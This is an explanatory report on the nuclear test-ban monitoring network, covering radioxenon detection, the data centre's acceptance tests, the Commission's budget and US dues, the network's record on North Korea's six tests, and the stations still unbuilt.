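Fuel spends months or years in a power reactor, so the longer-lived xenon-131m has time to build up. An explosion creates its fission products all at once, which leaves much more xenon-133m relative to xenon-131m. Medical isotope plants irradiate their uranium for only a few days, so their releases can look much more like those from an explosion.

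The evidence also fades quickly. By the figures in the table, the ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-131m falls to a sixth of its original value in a week, and xenon-135 is practically gone. Radioactive iodine from the explosion also complicates the calculation because it decays into more xenon. If a station detects only xenon-133, analysts have no ratio to examine and can only compare the amount with what that station normally records. Since 2008 the European Union has funded measurements of the usual xenon levels, more recently with help from Japan. In 2025 three mobile systems were collecting data in Japan, at Horonobe, Mutsu and Fukuoka.

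To find where a radioactive sample came from, analysts run a weather model backwards, tracing the air from the station to the places it could have passed through. Air moving at 10 metres a second covers about 860 kilometres a day, so after a week the source may be thousands of kilometres away, and errors in the wind data widen the region where it could lie. Samples from several stations can narrow that region. The evidence is strongest when a seismic event occurred inside it at the right time. After a suspicious tremor, analysts can also run the model forwards to predict which stations might detect gas, and when.

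### Testing the data centre itself

The data centre has operated every day for more than two decades, but the Commission has not finished formally showing that it meets its requirements, a process called commissioning. The first four of the commissioning plan's seven phases cover design and planning, and the last three bring the centre to full availability. In 2025 experts were still drafting the acceptance tests for the sixth phase.

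The Secretariat tried out some of these tests in September 2024. For three days' data, it compared the reviewed bulletin with a second list of events, which it calls the baseline, compiled independently several weeks later. Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues, in *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline*, report the results:

| Test | Target | Magnitude 4.0 and above | Magnitude 3.5 and above |
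|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline events also in the bulletin | At least 98% | 61 of 63 (96.8%) | 156 of 169 (92.3%) |
| Bulletin events not in the baseline | At most 4% | 1 of 62 (1.6%) | 16 of 172 (9.3%) |
| Matching events with overlapping location ellipses | At least 96% | 59 of 61 (96.7%) | 144 of 156 (92.3%) |

For the larger events, the bulletin met two of the three targets and missed the third by one event. With the lower cut-off, it missed all three. Saragiotis and colleagues think either cut-off would be reasonable, so whether the centre passes could depend on which one the member states choose. The trial was also short, covering three days and only 63 larger events. The Secretariat has planned another experiment for 2026.

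### Why the states judge

Under the treaty, the Secretariat analyses data and reports the results, and its staff may not take instructions from any government. Governments decide how to respond to a suspected violation. A party that suspects one can take its concern to the Executive Council, which would consult the parties involved and could ask a state to correct the problem by a deadline. A decision on a matter of substance would need 34 votes from the Council's 51 member states (CTBTO's text of the treaty sets out the procedure).

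The seismologists in Geneva had long assumed that states would judge compliance, and they already expected this when they reported on their 1991 trial. Leaving the judgement to states also made the treaty easier for both sides in the dispute over intelligence to accept. The United States would not have to hand its satellite evidence over to an international office, and non-aligned governments would have independent data to set against that evidence. The Secretariat also has a practical reason not to judge compliance itself. It depends on host governments to keep stations running, and if it accused one of them of a nuclear test, it could lose that government's cooperation and its own reputation for neutrality.

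States without their own experts are at the greatest disadvantage. The reviewed bulletin has 117 subscribers, but only 15 receive the screened version, which is meant to help them find suspicious events. Villagrán and colleagues suggest that this reflects a lack of interest, and note that the centre's training courses do not cover screening. The United States alleged that China conducted a test in June 2020. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on testing* notes that the Commission could neither confirm nor rule this out. A government with no seismologists therefore had to trust one of the two powers or find an outside expert.

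The treaty's Protocol provides for expert technical analysis, in which the data centre studies a particular event in more depth for a state that asks. The Secretariat is preparing software that compares the event's signals with those of past events and works out how the rock moved at the source. The analysis could give a small country much better evidence, but the country would still have to decide for itself whether the event was a nuclear test.

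## Who pays and how the money is raised

Every state that signs the treaty has to help pay for the Preparatory Commission, whether or not it ratifies. These yearly dues, called assessed contributions, pay for most of the Secretariat's work. The 2025 budget was $139.3 million. By the end of that year, 104 states had paid in full, and about 16% of the money was still unpaid.

### Shares and currencies

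The Commission bases its scale on the UN's. *United Nations Issues*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, explains that the UN revises its scale every three years according to each country's capacity to pay. Non-signatories such as India owe the Commission nothing, so it has to adjust the other states' shares to make up the total.

Under the UN scale that ran until 2024, the United States paid 22% and China 15.25%. If their shares at the Commission were similar, more than a third of the dues came from two countries that still have to ratify the treaty before it can enter into force.

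Each state owes part of its dues in dollars and part in euros. The 2025 budget was $81.5 million plus €57.8 million, so a state with a 1% share owed about $815,000 and €578,000. The Commission splits the bill because it has large costs in both currencies, and a budget entirely in dollars would buy less in Vienna whenever the dollar fell. Under the split, the states carry that risk. In July 2025 a euro cost about $1.17, so if the Commission had collected only dollars, counting each euro as one dollar, it would have been nearly $10 million short.

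The $139.3 million figure is based on an exchange rate of one dollar per euro. At the July 2025 rate, the same budget was worth about $149 million.

### What $3.15 billion paid for

From 1997 to 2025, the Commission's budgets totaled $1,773 million plus €1,175 million. CTBTO converts this to $3.15 billion at the July 2025 exchange rate. At the one-to-one rate used in the annual budgets, the total would be $2.95 billion.

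The larger total averages $108 million a year, but that figure doesn't represent a typical year. The Commission started with a budget of a few million dollars, and by 2007 it was spending about $100 million a year, according to The Washington Times (2007). The average is also not adjusted for inflation, and a dollar bought far more in 1997 than in 2025.

The General Fund covers most running costs, such as salaries, and a separate Capital Investment Fund pays for installing and upgrading stations. In 2025 the Commission spent $122.5 million from the General Fund, $23.5 million from the Capital Investment Fund and $11.9 million from multi-year funds. The total exceeded the year's budget, partly because it included surplus money from earlier years.

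Since 1997 the Capital Investment Fund has received $557.57 million, about 18% of the total. Dividing that by the 301 installed stations gives roughly $1.85 million each. This is a poor guide to what a new station costs, for several reasons:

- Some stations already existed and needed only new equipment, while others started from bare ground. The American offer for the hydrophone station at Crozet alone was almost 14 times the average.
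- The fund also pays for upgrades, so some of the money went into stations that had already been built once.
- Host governments and donors have paid for some of the work themselves, and their spending is not in the total.

The fund has received more than five times Working Group B's 1997 estimate of the cost of equipping the whole network, although inflation and later upgrades account for some of the difference.

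The other $2.6 billion, about $89 million a year, went mostly on running the stations and the data centre, preparing for inspections, and administration. Construction was the smaller part of the cost, and governments that wanted a monitoring network had to keep paying for it every year.

### Washington's dues

The United States pays the most, and it has withheld some of its dues to object to parts of the Commission's work. In 2002 the Bush administration, which opposed the treaty, began withholding about $800,000 a year meant for on-site inspections because it doubted they would be effective. This was only about 3.5% of the country's $23 million annual dues.

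Much larger shortfalls followed. For 2006 the State Department asked Congress for only $14 million, citing cuts across its budget. The department meant to ask for more the following year but missed the deadline for revising its figures. By May 2007 the United States owed $38 million. The inspection money can account for only about $4 million or $5 million of that. Congress had approved a $14 million payment, but the money had not reached Vienna, and officials could not explain why.

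A state that has not paid in full within a year of receiving its bill loses its vote in the Commission, the organization's spokeswoman told The Washington Times. The United States lost its vote that month. The penalty was fairly mild, because the Commission prefers consensus to voting and the United States still received all the data. Some of the administration's political appointees made this point. One official said the arrears also kept Americans from working at the organization.

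US intelligence officials were more worried. The Commission could put stations in countries that would never let the United States build one, including China and Iran. It had warned that it could not finish the network without US money, and it feared that other governments would follow the United States and stop paying. Four years later, under President Obama, the United States made its offer for Crozet, which was worth more than its full dues for 2007.

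In 2016 and 2017, Representative Joe Wilson and Senator Tom Cotton, both Republicans, introduced bills to stop all American funding for the Commission except for the monitoring network. The House added Wilson's 2017 bill to its annual defence bill by voice vote. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission Verification Regime at Risk* (2017) objected that the bills did not mention the data centre, without which most countries could not use the stations' raw signals.

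The objection is sound, although the United States would have suffered less than most countries because it has its own analysts and software. It would still have lost something, because other governments are more likely to believe an independent office in Vienna than an American accusation. At the end of 2025 the data centre's division employed 103 of the Secretariat's 325 fixed-term staff, more than the 78 in the division that looks after the stations.

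The bills did not lead to a lasting cut on the scale their sponsors wanted. In 2024 the Commission collected 95.4% of the dues owed in dollars and 93.4% of those owed in euros. The United States owes 22% of the total, so even if all the unpaid dues were American, it withheld at most about a fifth of its dollar dues and three-tenths of its euro dues that year.

For 2025 the collection rates fell to 84.3% and 83.5%. CTBTO does not name the states that failed to pay, but a drop this large suggests that at least one major contributor was late. If the United States' share was still 22% and it had paid nothing, the Commission could have collected at most 78%. The United States therefore probably paid at least a quarter of its 2025 share, and perhaps all of it.

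The outlook for US funding is poor. In its 2027 budget request, the administration again proposed some of the deepest cuts in the government for the State Department and other foreign affairs agencies, according to *Proposed cuts to diplomacy and international assistance out of step*, an analysis by USGLC, which lobbies for foreign aid. In October 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described funding limits on two leading non-proliferation agencies. These were probably the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), so the limits may not apply to the test-ban Commission.

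Entry into force would not protect the test-ban organization if a large member decided not to pay. The chemical weapons treaty has been in force since 1997 and the United States is a party to it, but in November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full dues for 2026. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

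### A frozen budget and missing dues

In November 2025 the Commission adopted a zero-nominal-growth budget for 2026 and 2027, which keeps the total at $139.3 million whatever happens to prices. States had disagreed widely about how much to spend, and some wanted to cut overheads. *Philippines Lauded for Its Leadership in Passing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (2025), a Philippine government notice, credits the country's ambassador, who chaired Working Group A, with finding the compromise. The EU (2025) agreed with the Commission's Executive Secretary, Robert Floyd, that the freeze would affect efforts to keep the stations working.

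How much the freeze costs depends on inflation. The table shows what the budget would buy in 2025 prices at three possible rates.

| Annual inflation | 2026 budget in 2025 prices | 2027 budget in 2025 prices | Loss over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $136.6 million | $133.9 million | $8.1 million |
| 3% | $135.3 million | $131.3 million | $12.1 million |
| 4% | $134.0 million | $128.8 million | $15.9 million |

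The Commission's budget was already tight, so two years of this would be harder for it to manage than for most organizations. The budget grew by about 39% between 2007 and 2025, while prices rising at only 2% a year would have gone up by 43%. The number of stations rose from about 240 to 301 in the same period. This comparison is rough because it uses a round figure for 2007 and counts a euro as a dollar in 2025, but the Commission was probably running a larger network with little or no more money after inflation.

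Unpaid dues are a bigger problem than inflation in the short run. Assuming the states' dues for 2025 added up to the full budget, they still owed about $12.8 million and €9.5 million at the end of the year. That is nearly as much as the Capital Investment Fund spent in 2025, and more than five times what the 2026 budget would lose to 3% inflation. However, states may still pay what they owe, whereas the budget won't regain purchasing power lost to inflation unless they agree to increase it.

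The Commission also had a cash surplus of $26.1 million from 2022 and 2023, and its member states gave up their claim to $12.4 million of it. They put $9.9 million towards keeping the monitoring stations working and most of the rest towards training and equipment for national experts. At 3% inflation, the $12.4 million would roughly cover what the freeze costs over two years. But the states can spend it only once, and $9.9 million is about five months of spending from the Capital Investment Fund at the 2025 rate.

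Collection had improved slightly by May 2026, when the EU (2026) asked the Secretariat for its contingency plans in case states still did not pay. The Secretariat had also proposed an update to the 2027 budget, and Working Group A asked for a revised version. The full Commission still had no consensus when it met in June, although the EU (2026) supported the original proposal. The Secretariat presented its revision in July. The EU (2026) backed the revision in a statement to Working Group B, which met from late August, and again urged every state to pay.

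The budget squeeze has not visibly harmed the network's output so far, and data availability remained high in the first half of 2026. But a station can run for years on old equipment, so the effects of delaying a replacement may not appear until well after the budget that caused the delay.

### Gifts and their conditions

Governments give money, equipment and staff on top of their dues. In 2025, 13 states did so, including Australia, France, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States. Of the regular donors for which there is a running total, the EU has given the most, with more than €36 million since 2006, separately from its member states' dues. That is about €1.8 million a year, or just over 1% of the Commission's current budget.

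Some donations fill gaps in the Commission's regular budget. Host countries are responsible for maintaining auxiliary seismic stations, and the budget covers only the cost of authenticating the stations' data and sending it to Vienna. If a poor country cannot afford to repair its station, the Secretariat has to find a donor. The EU's grant includes money for these stations and for experts from developing countries to take part in the Commission's technical meetings.

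Other contributions are equipment or software that donors developed for themselves. France's atomic energy commission has lent the Secretariat a new xenon detector, which the Secretariat uses to train staff and station operators before similar machines go into the network (CTBTO, 2025). Canada promised gamma-ray imaging equipment for the 2026 inspection exercise in Namibia, along with money for temporary staff and logistics. The United States is sharing the software it is writing for its own national data centre, and the Vienna centre is using it as the basis for its next system for analysing seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data. Experts from 25 National Data Centres have been testing the part that analysts use.

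Such gifts could let rich countries set the priorities. A donor chooses what to pay for, as Canada is doing with a gift to strengthen inspections, and members don't vote on whether xenon detection deserves more money than a broken seismometer in Africa. The Secretariat says it looks for gifts that fit the Commission's own goals, but free equipment is hard to turn down when the regular budget is frozen. Withholding dues can have the same effect. The Bush administration tried to weaken inspections by refusing to pay for them.

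The donations are too small for donors to take over the whole programme, and many support work that the treaty requires anyway. Donors have the most influence where the Commission comes to depend on something that only one of them supplies. If one government withdrew a grant, another could replace it fairly easily, but the Secretariat would find it much harder to replace the American software, or to maintain it alone if the United States stopped sending new versions.

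## North Korea's six tests as trials of an unfinished network

Only six declared nuclear explosions have taken place since the network's first stations were certified in 2000. North Korea set off all six underground at Punggye-ri, in the north-east of the country. Seismic stations recorded every one, but radioactive xenon, which can show that an explosion was nuclear, provided reasonably good evidence after only two, in 2006 and 2013.

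### Eleven years of tests

The table follows the Secretariat's public accounts, from CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* to CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017). DPRK is short for North Korea's official name. For the two tests in 2016, the table uses the data centre's final figures. The 2017 number of installed stations is for the end of June and comes from CTBTO (2017). Location uncertainty is the area of the ellipse after the analysts' review.

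| Test | Network at the time | Stations that detected it | Body-wave magnitude | First results | Location uncertainty | Xenon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | About 60% of stations in use | 22 | 4.1 | Under 2 hours | 880 km² | Yes, after two weeks |
| 25 May 2009 | 75% of facilities in place | 61 | 4.5 | 1.5 hours | 265 km² | None |
| 12 February 2013 | Over 85% of facilities running | 96 | 4.9 | Just over 1 hour | 181 km² | Yes, after 55 days |
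| 6 January 2016 | 149 of 170 seismic stations certified | 102 | 4.8 | About 1 hour | 193 km² | Inconclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | About 90% of facilities running | 108 | 5.1 | Shortly afterwards | 153 km² | None reported |
| 3 September 2017 | 292 of 321 stations installed | 134 | 6.1 | About 1 hour | 109 km² | Inconclusive |

The second test, in 2009, was recorded by 61 stations, up from 22 for the first in 2006, probably mostly because the explosion was larger. The network also grew between the tests, from 89 seismic stations to 130, according to CTBTO's *2009 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2009). About a quarter of the stations recorded the 2006 test, and at that rate only about 32 of the 130 would have recorded the second. Nearly half did, and the magnitudes imply that the ground moved about 2.7 times as much in 2009. The new stations mattered most near the test site, where three of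 the five closest seismic arrays were new or upgraded.

The January 2016 explosion was slightly smaller than the one in 2013. A few more stations detected it, but the location was a little less precise. By then most of the seismic network was in place, and precision depended mainly on the size of the explosion.

The more useful improvement was in the precision of the automatic locations. In 2006 the first automatic location had an uncertainty of 2,389 square kilometres, more than twice the 1,000 that the treaty allows for an on-site inspection. It came under that limit only with the analysts' review two days later. In 2009 the first automatic location had an uncertainty of 860 square kilometres, so if the treaty had been in force, a government could have used it to request an inspection that same morning.

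About eight minutes after the 2017 explosion, the stations recorded another event at roughly the same place but two magnitude units smaller. The data centre ruled out a second explosion, and by April 2018 the evidence pointed to the collapse of the underground cavity. By then the network had detected more than 30 aftershocks.

### Why an explosion may not be a nuclear test

The seismic records showed clearly that these were explosions. The CTBTO compared the 2006 test with a magnitude 3.9 earthquake that occurred less than 80 kilometres away in 2002. The same South Korean station recorded both, and the two traces looked quite different.

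But a large enough charge of chemical explosive, buried in the same tunnel, would have produced a very similar record. This was a real possibility in 2006, when the explosion was equivalent to only about 500 tons of TNT. It was very unlikely in 2017, since nobody could bury 100,000 tons of TNT unnoticed. Fedchenko likewise writes in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, that an explosion as large as the one in 2017 leaves little doubt, though strictly speaking seismic data alone cannot confirm that it was nuclear.

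Radioactive xenon can show that an explosion was nuclear, because chemical explosives produce none, but small tests, for which this evidence is most needed, produce the least xenon. Xenon also reveals little about the bomb. North Korea said that it had tested a hydrogen bomb in 2017, and most experts found this plausible, but Fedchenko notes that settling the question would require radioactive particles from the explosion.

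### The search for xenon

In October 2006 the network had ten noble gas systems, all of them experimental and none close to North Korea. Weather models showed that the wind would carry any escaping gas to Yellowknife in northern Canada, 7,500 kilometres away. It would arrive on about 22 October, with peaks on the 23rd and 27th. According to the CTBTO, the Yellowknife station measured raised levels of xenon-133 on the 21st and 25th, with lower levels in between. The double peak matched the forecast but came about two days early.

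Analysts then traced the air backwards to check for other known sources closer to the station. They concluded that the most realistic explanation was a release typical of a one-kiloton nuclear explosion in North Korea. They could not tell from the double peak when the gas had escaped, because the models predicted the same pattern for releases up to two days later. Filters from particle stations in Japan and Alaska showed nothing, even when laboratories measured them again. Signatories received a briefing on the xenon on 10 November, a month after the test.

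By May 2009 the network had 22 noble gas systems, some of them near North Korea, and the Secretariat expected quicker results. CTBTO's *Homing in on the event* (2009) forecast that gas could reach a station within seven to nine days. None did, although the stations at Ussuriysk in Russia, Takasaki in Japan and Guangzhou in China were working at full performance. CTBTO (2009) calculated that if the explosion was nuclear, more than 99.9% of the xenon must have stayed underground at first. The stations would also have detected any later leak as large as those the network was designed to catch.

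The Secretariat's experts called this result somewhat surprising, but tests that leak little are common. In the same issue of the organization's magazine, the physicist David Hafemeister cited figures showing that 126 of 723 American tests had released radioactive material into the air. The rest, about five in six, had released none or too little for the instruments of the time to detect. The experts added that a government can't count on a test leaking so little, because it can't know beforehand how well the rock will contain the gas or where the wind will blow. That uncertainty may deter a government from testing, but it doesn't give other states any evidence if the gas stays underground.

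By mid-March 2013, the stations had found nothing they could attribute to the February test. On 7 and 8 April, Takasaki collected air containing both xenon-133 and xenon-131m, and Ussuriysk recorded lower levels a few days later. When Takasaki took its samples, only about 0.07% of any xenon-133 from the test would have remained, compared with 4% of the slower-decaying xenon-131m. The ratio of the two therefore gave a rough date for their origin, which CTBTO (2013) found consistent with nuclear fission more than 50 days earlier. When the Secretariat announced the finding, it was still checking whether reactors or other sources could explain the xenon.

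Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues (2014) identified the test as the likely source in *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System*. The readings were unlike any before at those two stations, and explaining them all required more than one release of gas, about seven weeks after the explosion. The ratio did not indicate whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium. It is unclear how the gas escaped. Workers may have opened a tunnel, or low air pressure may have drawn the gas up through the rock.

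The January 2016 test left a weaker trace. About six weeks later, five consecutive samples at Takasaki contained raised levels of xenon-133. On 11 March the Secretariat said that several recent readings could have come from the test or from something else (CTBTO, *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test*, 2016). De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test*, examined 50 samples from three stations and tried every point on a map of the region as the possible source. The readings fitted a release from the test site but not a normal release from any single civilian plant, although the team could not exclude a source close to Takasaki.

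This time the station detected no second isotope that could date the gas. According to the calculations, any xenon-131m from the test would have been just too weak for it to detect. Takasaki had also measured unusually high xenon-133 on six occasions in 2015, when North Korea conducted no tests. The case for a link to the test therefore relies mostly on evidence from the wind and is much weaker than in 2013. Fedchenko's list records no xenon finding for either test in 2016.

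After the 2017 test, the Secretariat sent three particle samples from Ussuriysk to laboratories for further analysis, according to Kalinowski, Liu and colleagues (2018). In mid-October the same station recorded a few raised noble gas levels. The Secretariat concluded that it could not link any of the network's readings unambiguously to the test. South Korea's nuclear safety commission, however, announced that it had found xenon-133 in its own samples from the ground, air and sea. The CTBTO's website later stated that there had been "no radioactivity detected from the test or any aftershocks", which is firmer than the evidence allows, because the network did detect xenon and nobody could show where it came from.

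### What governments could see for themselves

Several governments could detect these explosions without data from Vienna. In 2017 American, Russian, Chinese, South Korean and Swedish institutions published their own magnitude estimates, which ranged from 5.7 to 6.3. The data centre's figure was 6.1. A Chinese-led study used 255 stations from the Chinese and Japanese national networks and from open scientific ones, nearly twice the number of treaty stations that had detected the test (Seismological Society of America). Satellite radar showed that part of the mountain above the explosion had moved by several metres.

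National equipment also helped in the search for gas. In 2006, a Swedish system similar to those in the network detected xenon from the test, according to *Innovative concept for a major breakthrough in atmospheric radioactive xenon detection*. The evidence from 2013 came from two of the network's own stations.

The network gave all signatories a common set of data on North Korea's tests, although the world would have known about the large explosions without it. On the day of the 2017 test, the Japanese institute JIIA published an analysis by Japan's National Data Centre. The centre's experts used the network's seismic records to identify an explosion. They cautioned that only radioactive traces could confirm that it was nuclear, and that all the air samples measured that day had been taken before the test. In 2013 Australian scientists combined the network's data with data from national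 stations (DFAT's *Detection and Analysis of the DPRK Nuclear Test in February 2013*). A country with no stations of its own could have done much the same work if it had the experts.

### What changed in Vienna

The Commission met in special session four days after North Korea's first test in 2006, and the Secretariat called for a faster build-up, especially of radionuclide stations. The Secretariat certified 65 more stations by May 2009, or about 25 a year. That was slower than in 2003, so there is little sign that the test sped up construction overall. The test is more likely to have sped up work on the xenon network, which gained 12 systems in under three years. It had gained ten in the previous nine years, partly because nobody sold suitable equipment in 1997.

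Between the 2009 test and the next one, the number of seismic stations grew to 160 and the number of noble gas systems to 30. Some of this growth would have happened without a test, since the treaty already required the stations.

After the 2013 test, analysts worked around the clock and issued the reviewed bulletin by about 17:00 UTC the next day, compared with two days after the test in 2006 (CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013)). The late detection of xenon also gave the Secretariat a reason to keep watching for weeks, and after the next test it was still looking for it in March.

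**After January 2016.** The Commission met the day after the explosion.

Member states had a technical briefing at 10:30 a.m. Vienna time, eight hours after the September 2016 explosion, according to CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016). Lassina Zerbo, the head of the Secretariat, later wrote in CTBTO's *Annual Report 2016* (2017) that the network and data centre were "nearing full maturity".

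The Commission again met the day after the 2017 test. The Secretariat had its laboratories recheck samples, and its scientists continued to examine xenon readings into the autumn.

### Has the network proved itself?

Good evidence supports Zerbo's claim as it applies to detection. The network detected all six declared tests. In 2009 and 2013, governments had the first automatic location before North Korea announced anything.

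Six detections are a small sample, and a system that caught only 70% of tests would still have a 12% chance of catching all six. But even the weakest test, in 2006, registered at 13 primary stations, and the data centre needs only three to put an event in its reviewed bulletin.

The tests were also unusually easy trials for the network in some respects. North Korea publicly announced the first one several days in advance. From then on everybody knew the site and could watch it from space. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Claims Hydrogen Bomb Test*, satellite images showed North Korea digging at the tunnel for more than a year before the January 2016 test.

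This knowledge helped a great deal with the reviewed bulletins, which take longer to produce, but made little difference to the automatic lists, because the software behind them searches the whole world in the same way every day. In 2006 the Secretariat took staff off other tasks to finish the reviewed bulletin in two days, and in 2009 it delayed the bulletins for other days. After the first test, it admitted that such a demonstration was valid only for exceptional circumstances. A government hoping to hide a test would give no warning, so the evidence might be reviewed on the normal schedule, which had a target of ten days.

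Most of the explosions were also well above the 1 kiloton that the negotiators had designed the network to detect. *North Korea Nuclear Tests*, a web page that gives estimates by the seismologist Yao and colleagues, puts the last five at between 8 and 109 kilotons. Estimates made soon after the 2009 test were lower, at 3 or 4 kilotons, but still above the design level. The objection does not apply to the first test, in 2006, which Yao puts at 0.48 kilotons and Hafemeister at 0.6. The network's detection of that explosion, with only about 60% of its stations in use, was its best result in the series.

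The harder objection is that the network has had few other trials. North Korea's tests all took place underground in the same region, which has many seismic stations. They barely tested the hydroacoustic and infrasound networks. Two infrasound stations detected the 2013 test, and one infrasound and two hydroacoustic stations detected the 2017 test. The six tests therefore reveal very little about how the network would handle an explosion over the southern Pacific.

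Defenders can reply that the network faces a trial every day. In *North Korea*, Pearce, the head of the data centre's analysis section, points out that the 2006 explosion was one of more than 100 events in that day's bulletin. Most were earthquakes, and some may have been mine blasts. Software screened out the events that were clearly natural, leaving only ten, including the test. The Secretariat's trial of September 2024, in which the bulletin missed only two of the events as large as the 2006 test, is a much better measure of reliability than six explosions at one site.

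Chemical explosions and other sources at precisely known locations help test the infrasound and hydroacoustic networks, which North Korea's nuclear explosions hardly tested. Before 2007, scientists had already studied the infrasound from a fuel depot that blew up near London in 2005 and from moderately sized experimental explosions high in the atmosphere. Others had used a controlled sound source in the Southern Ocean to check how accurately hydroacoustic stations could locate an event.

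Neither earthquakes nor chemical explosions can show whether the network would recognize a secret test as nuclear. In 2013 and 2016, analysts interpreted faint traces of xenon by comparing them with an explosion whose time and place they already knew. Interpreting radioactive traces is much harder without an announcement, as in May 2010, when stations in East Asia detected an unusual mixture of radioactive substances. De Geer's *Reinforced evidence of a low-yield nuclear test in North Korea on 11 May 2010* attributes the mixture to a small, undeclared test, but other experts dispute this.

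## Stations never built and data not sent

North Korea tested in a region that the network covers well. Coverage is thinner elsewhere. At the end of 2025, 28 of the treaty's 321 stations were still uncertified, and even a certified station is of little use if its host does not send the data. The 28 were at these stages, according to CTBTO:

| Type of station | Certified | Installed, not certified | Under construction | Contract under negotiation | Not started |
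|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 45 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 110 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Infrasound | 54 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Radionuclide | 73 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| **Total** | **293** | **8** | **2** | **5** | **13** |

The numbers in the last two columns hardly fall. In September 2017, CTBTO's *International Monitoring System* (2017) listed 17 facilities in planning, including laboratories. The Secretariat certified 18 more facilities over the next eight years, but at the end of 2025, construction had not begun on 20 (18 stations and two laboratories). The categories may not match exactly, but nearly all the progress seems to have come from facilities where construction had already begun by 2017.

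### Where the missing stations are

Frantz, Khan and Prasad list the unbuilt facilities by country in a collection of fellowship papers published by the CTBTO (2026). Their list and an infrasound station that China is building account for all 20 stations not yet installed. The obstacles in the table are partly inference, because the CTBTO's status table gives no reasons for the delays.

| Host | Stations not installed | Likely main obstacle |
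|---|---|---|
| None named | Primary seismic, auxiliary seismic, infrasound, radionuclide | India withdrew its stations in 1996 |
| Pakistan | Primary seismic, infrasound | Has not signed the treaty |
| Iran | Infrasound, radionuclide | Distrust of the monitoring system |
| Egypt | Primary and auxiliary seismic | Regional politics, including Israel's position |
| Central African Republic | Primary seismic, infrasound | Civil war |
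| Libya | Radionuclide | Civil war |
| Ethiopia | Radionuclide | Probably armed conflict |
| Brazil | Radionuclide | Unclear; there is no facility agreement to ease customs and tax |
| Nepal | Auxiliary seismic | Probably cost, since the host pays for upkeep |
| South Africa | Radionuclide | Remote site on Marion Island |
| United Kingdom | Radionuclide | Site at Halley, on an Antarctic ice shelf |
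| China | Infrasound | Under construction |
| United States | Infrasound | Remote Antarctic site; installed in February 2026 |

The four entries without a host all appear where India would come alphabetically. India has not signed the treaty, but a country that has not signed can still host a station. Saudi Arabia has not signed either, and its primary seismic station is not listed as missing.

A CTBTO official told Frantz and colleagues that governments hesitate to sign facility agreements partly because they worry that the sensors could reveal military movements and that other states could use the data for intelligence. Governments also worry about the cost of upkeep and the shortage of trained staff.

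Eight more stations have been installed but not certified, including six auxiliary seismic stations in China and Iran.

Most of the stations not yet certified are in one part of the world. China, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and the four entries that India left blank account for 24 of the treaty's 321 stations, and only seven of those 24 are certified, compared with 286 of the 297 elsewhere. All five countries are among the nine that must still ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, and China, India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons.

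Governments with strong objections to the treaty or to the monitoring tend not to complete their stations, and several of them are governments whose neighbours would most like to watch them. But suspicion of secret testing does not by itself predict that a country's stations will be missing. Russia has 32 certified facilities, the United States 37 and Israel three. War and remoteness explain most of the missing stations in Africa and Antarctica, where few people expect a secret test.

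### What a gap costs

Seismic waves travel so far that stations elsewhere can often make up for a missing one. In October 2024, two earthquakes in Iran, of magnitudes 4.0 and 4.2, set off rumours of a nuclear test. The Secretariat used data from more than 25 stations to identify the earthquakes, according to CTBTO (2024). But a much smaller explosion might show up at only the nearest few stations.

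Robert Floyd, the Secretariat's head, told Abdulla in *UN nuclear watchdog admits it can't catch every nuclear test* that the unfinished network would detect any explosion of at least 500 tonnes of TNT, but that confidence drops sharply below that. The threshold is lower in many regions. In another CTBTO fellowship paper, Yaghoubi and Alkaabi put it at about magnitude 3.25 around Semnan, in northern Iran. They equate magnitude 3.5 in hard rock with roughly 100 tons, so 3.25 would be perhaps 50 or 60 tons.

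Yaghoubi and Alkaabi also estimate that detection thresholds in critical regions would fall by 0.25 to 0.5 magnitude units if auxiliary stations sent data continuously instead of on request. The network could then detect explosions roughly 1.6 to 4 times smaller, mostly using existing stations.

Missing stations also mean that the network locates events less accurately. In the planners' 1995 simulations, a network with 130 auxiliary stations met the location goal on nearly all land, while one with 100 often missed it near coasts. The network now has 110 certified auxiliary stations, and in 2024 auxiliary stations delivered 84% of their data on average, according to CTBTO. That is about as much data as 93 stations would supply if they delivered all of it, which is fewer than the 100 in the smaller simulated network. The comparison is rough, since an outage matters only if the data centre needs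 that station at the time.

South Asia probably loses the most coverage. If India had kept its place on the list, seven of the 20 uninstalled stations would be there. Stations in Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan cover the region from the north, but locating an explosion accurately requires stations on every side. Four of the six missing infrasound stations belong to China, Iran, Pakistan and the blank Indian entry, so they leave one large gap. Several small gaps would do less harm, because locating an explosion takes bearings from two stations.

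Neighbouring stations are least able to make up for a missing one when the evidence is radioactive, because the wind has to carry it to them. The designers wanted the noble gas network to have about a 90% chance of detecting an explosion within ten days, according to *Xenon-133 Coverage of Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*. Their design had 40 systems, of which 32 were in place at the end of 2025 and 26 were certified. At the 2024 data availability rate of 87%, the certified systems supply as much data as about 23 systems with full availability. If the gas takes five more days to reach the next station, the xenon-133 loses about half its radioactivity in that time and also becomes more diluted.

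### Russia's silent stations in 2019

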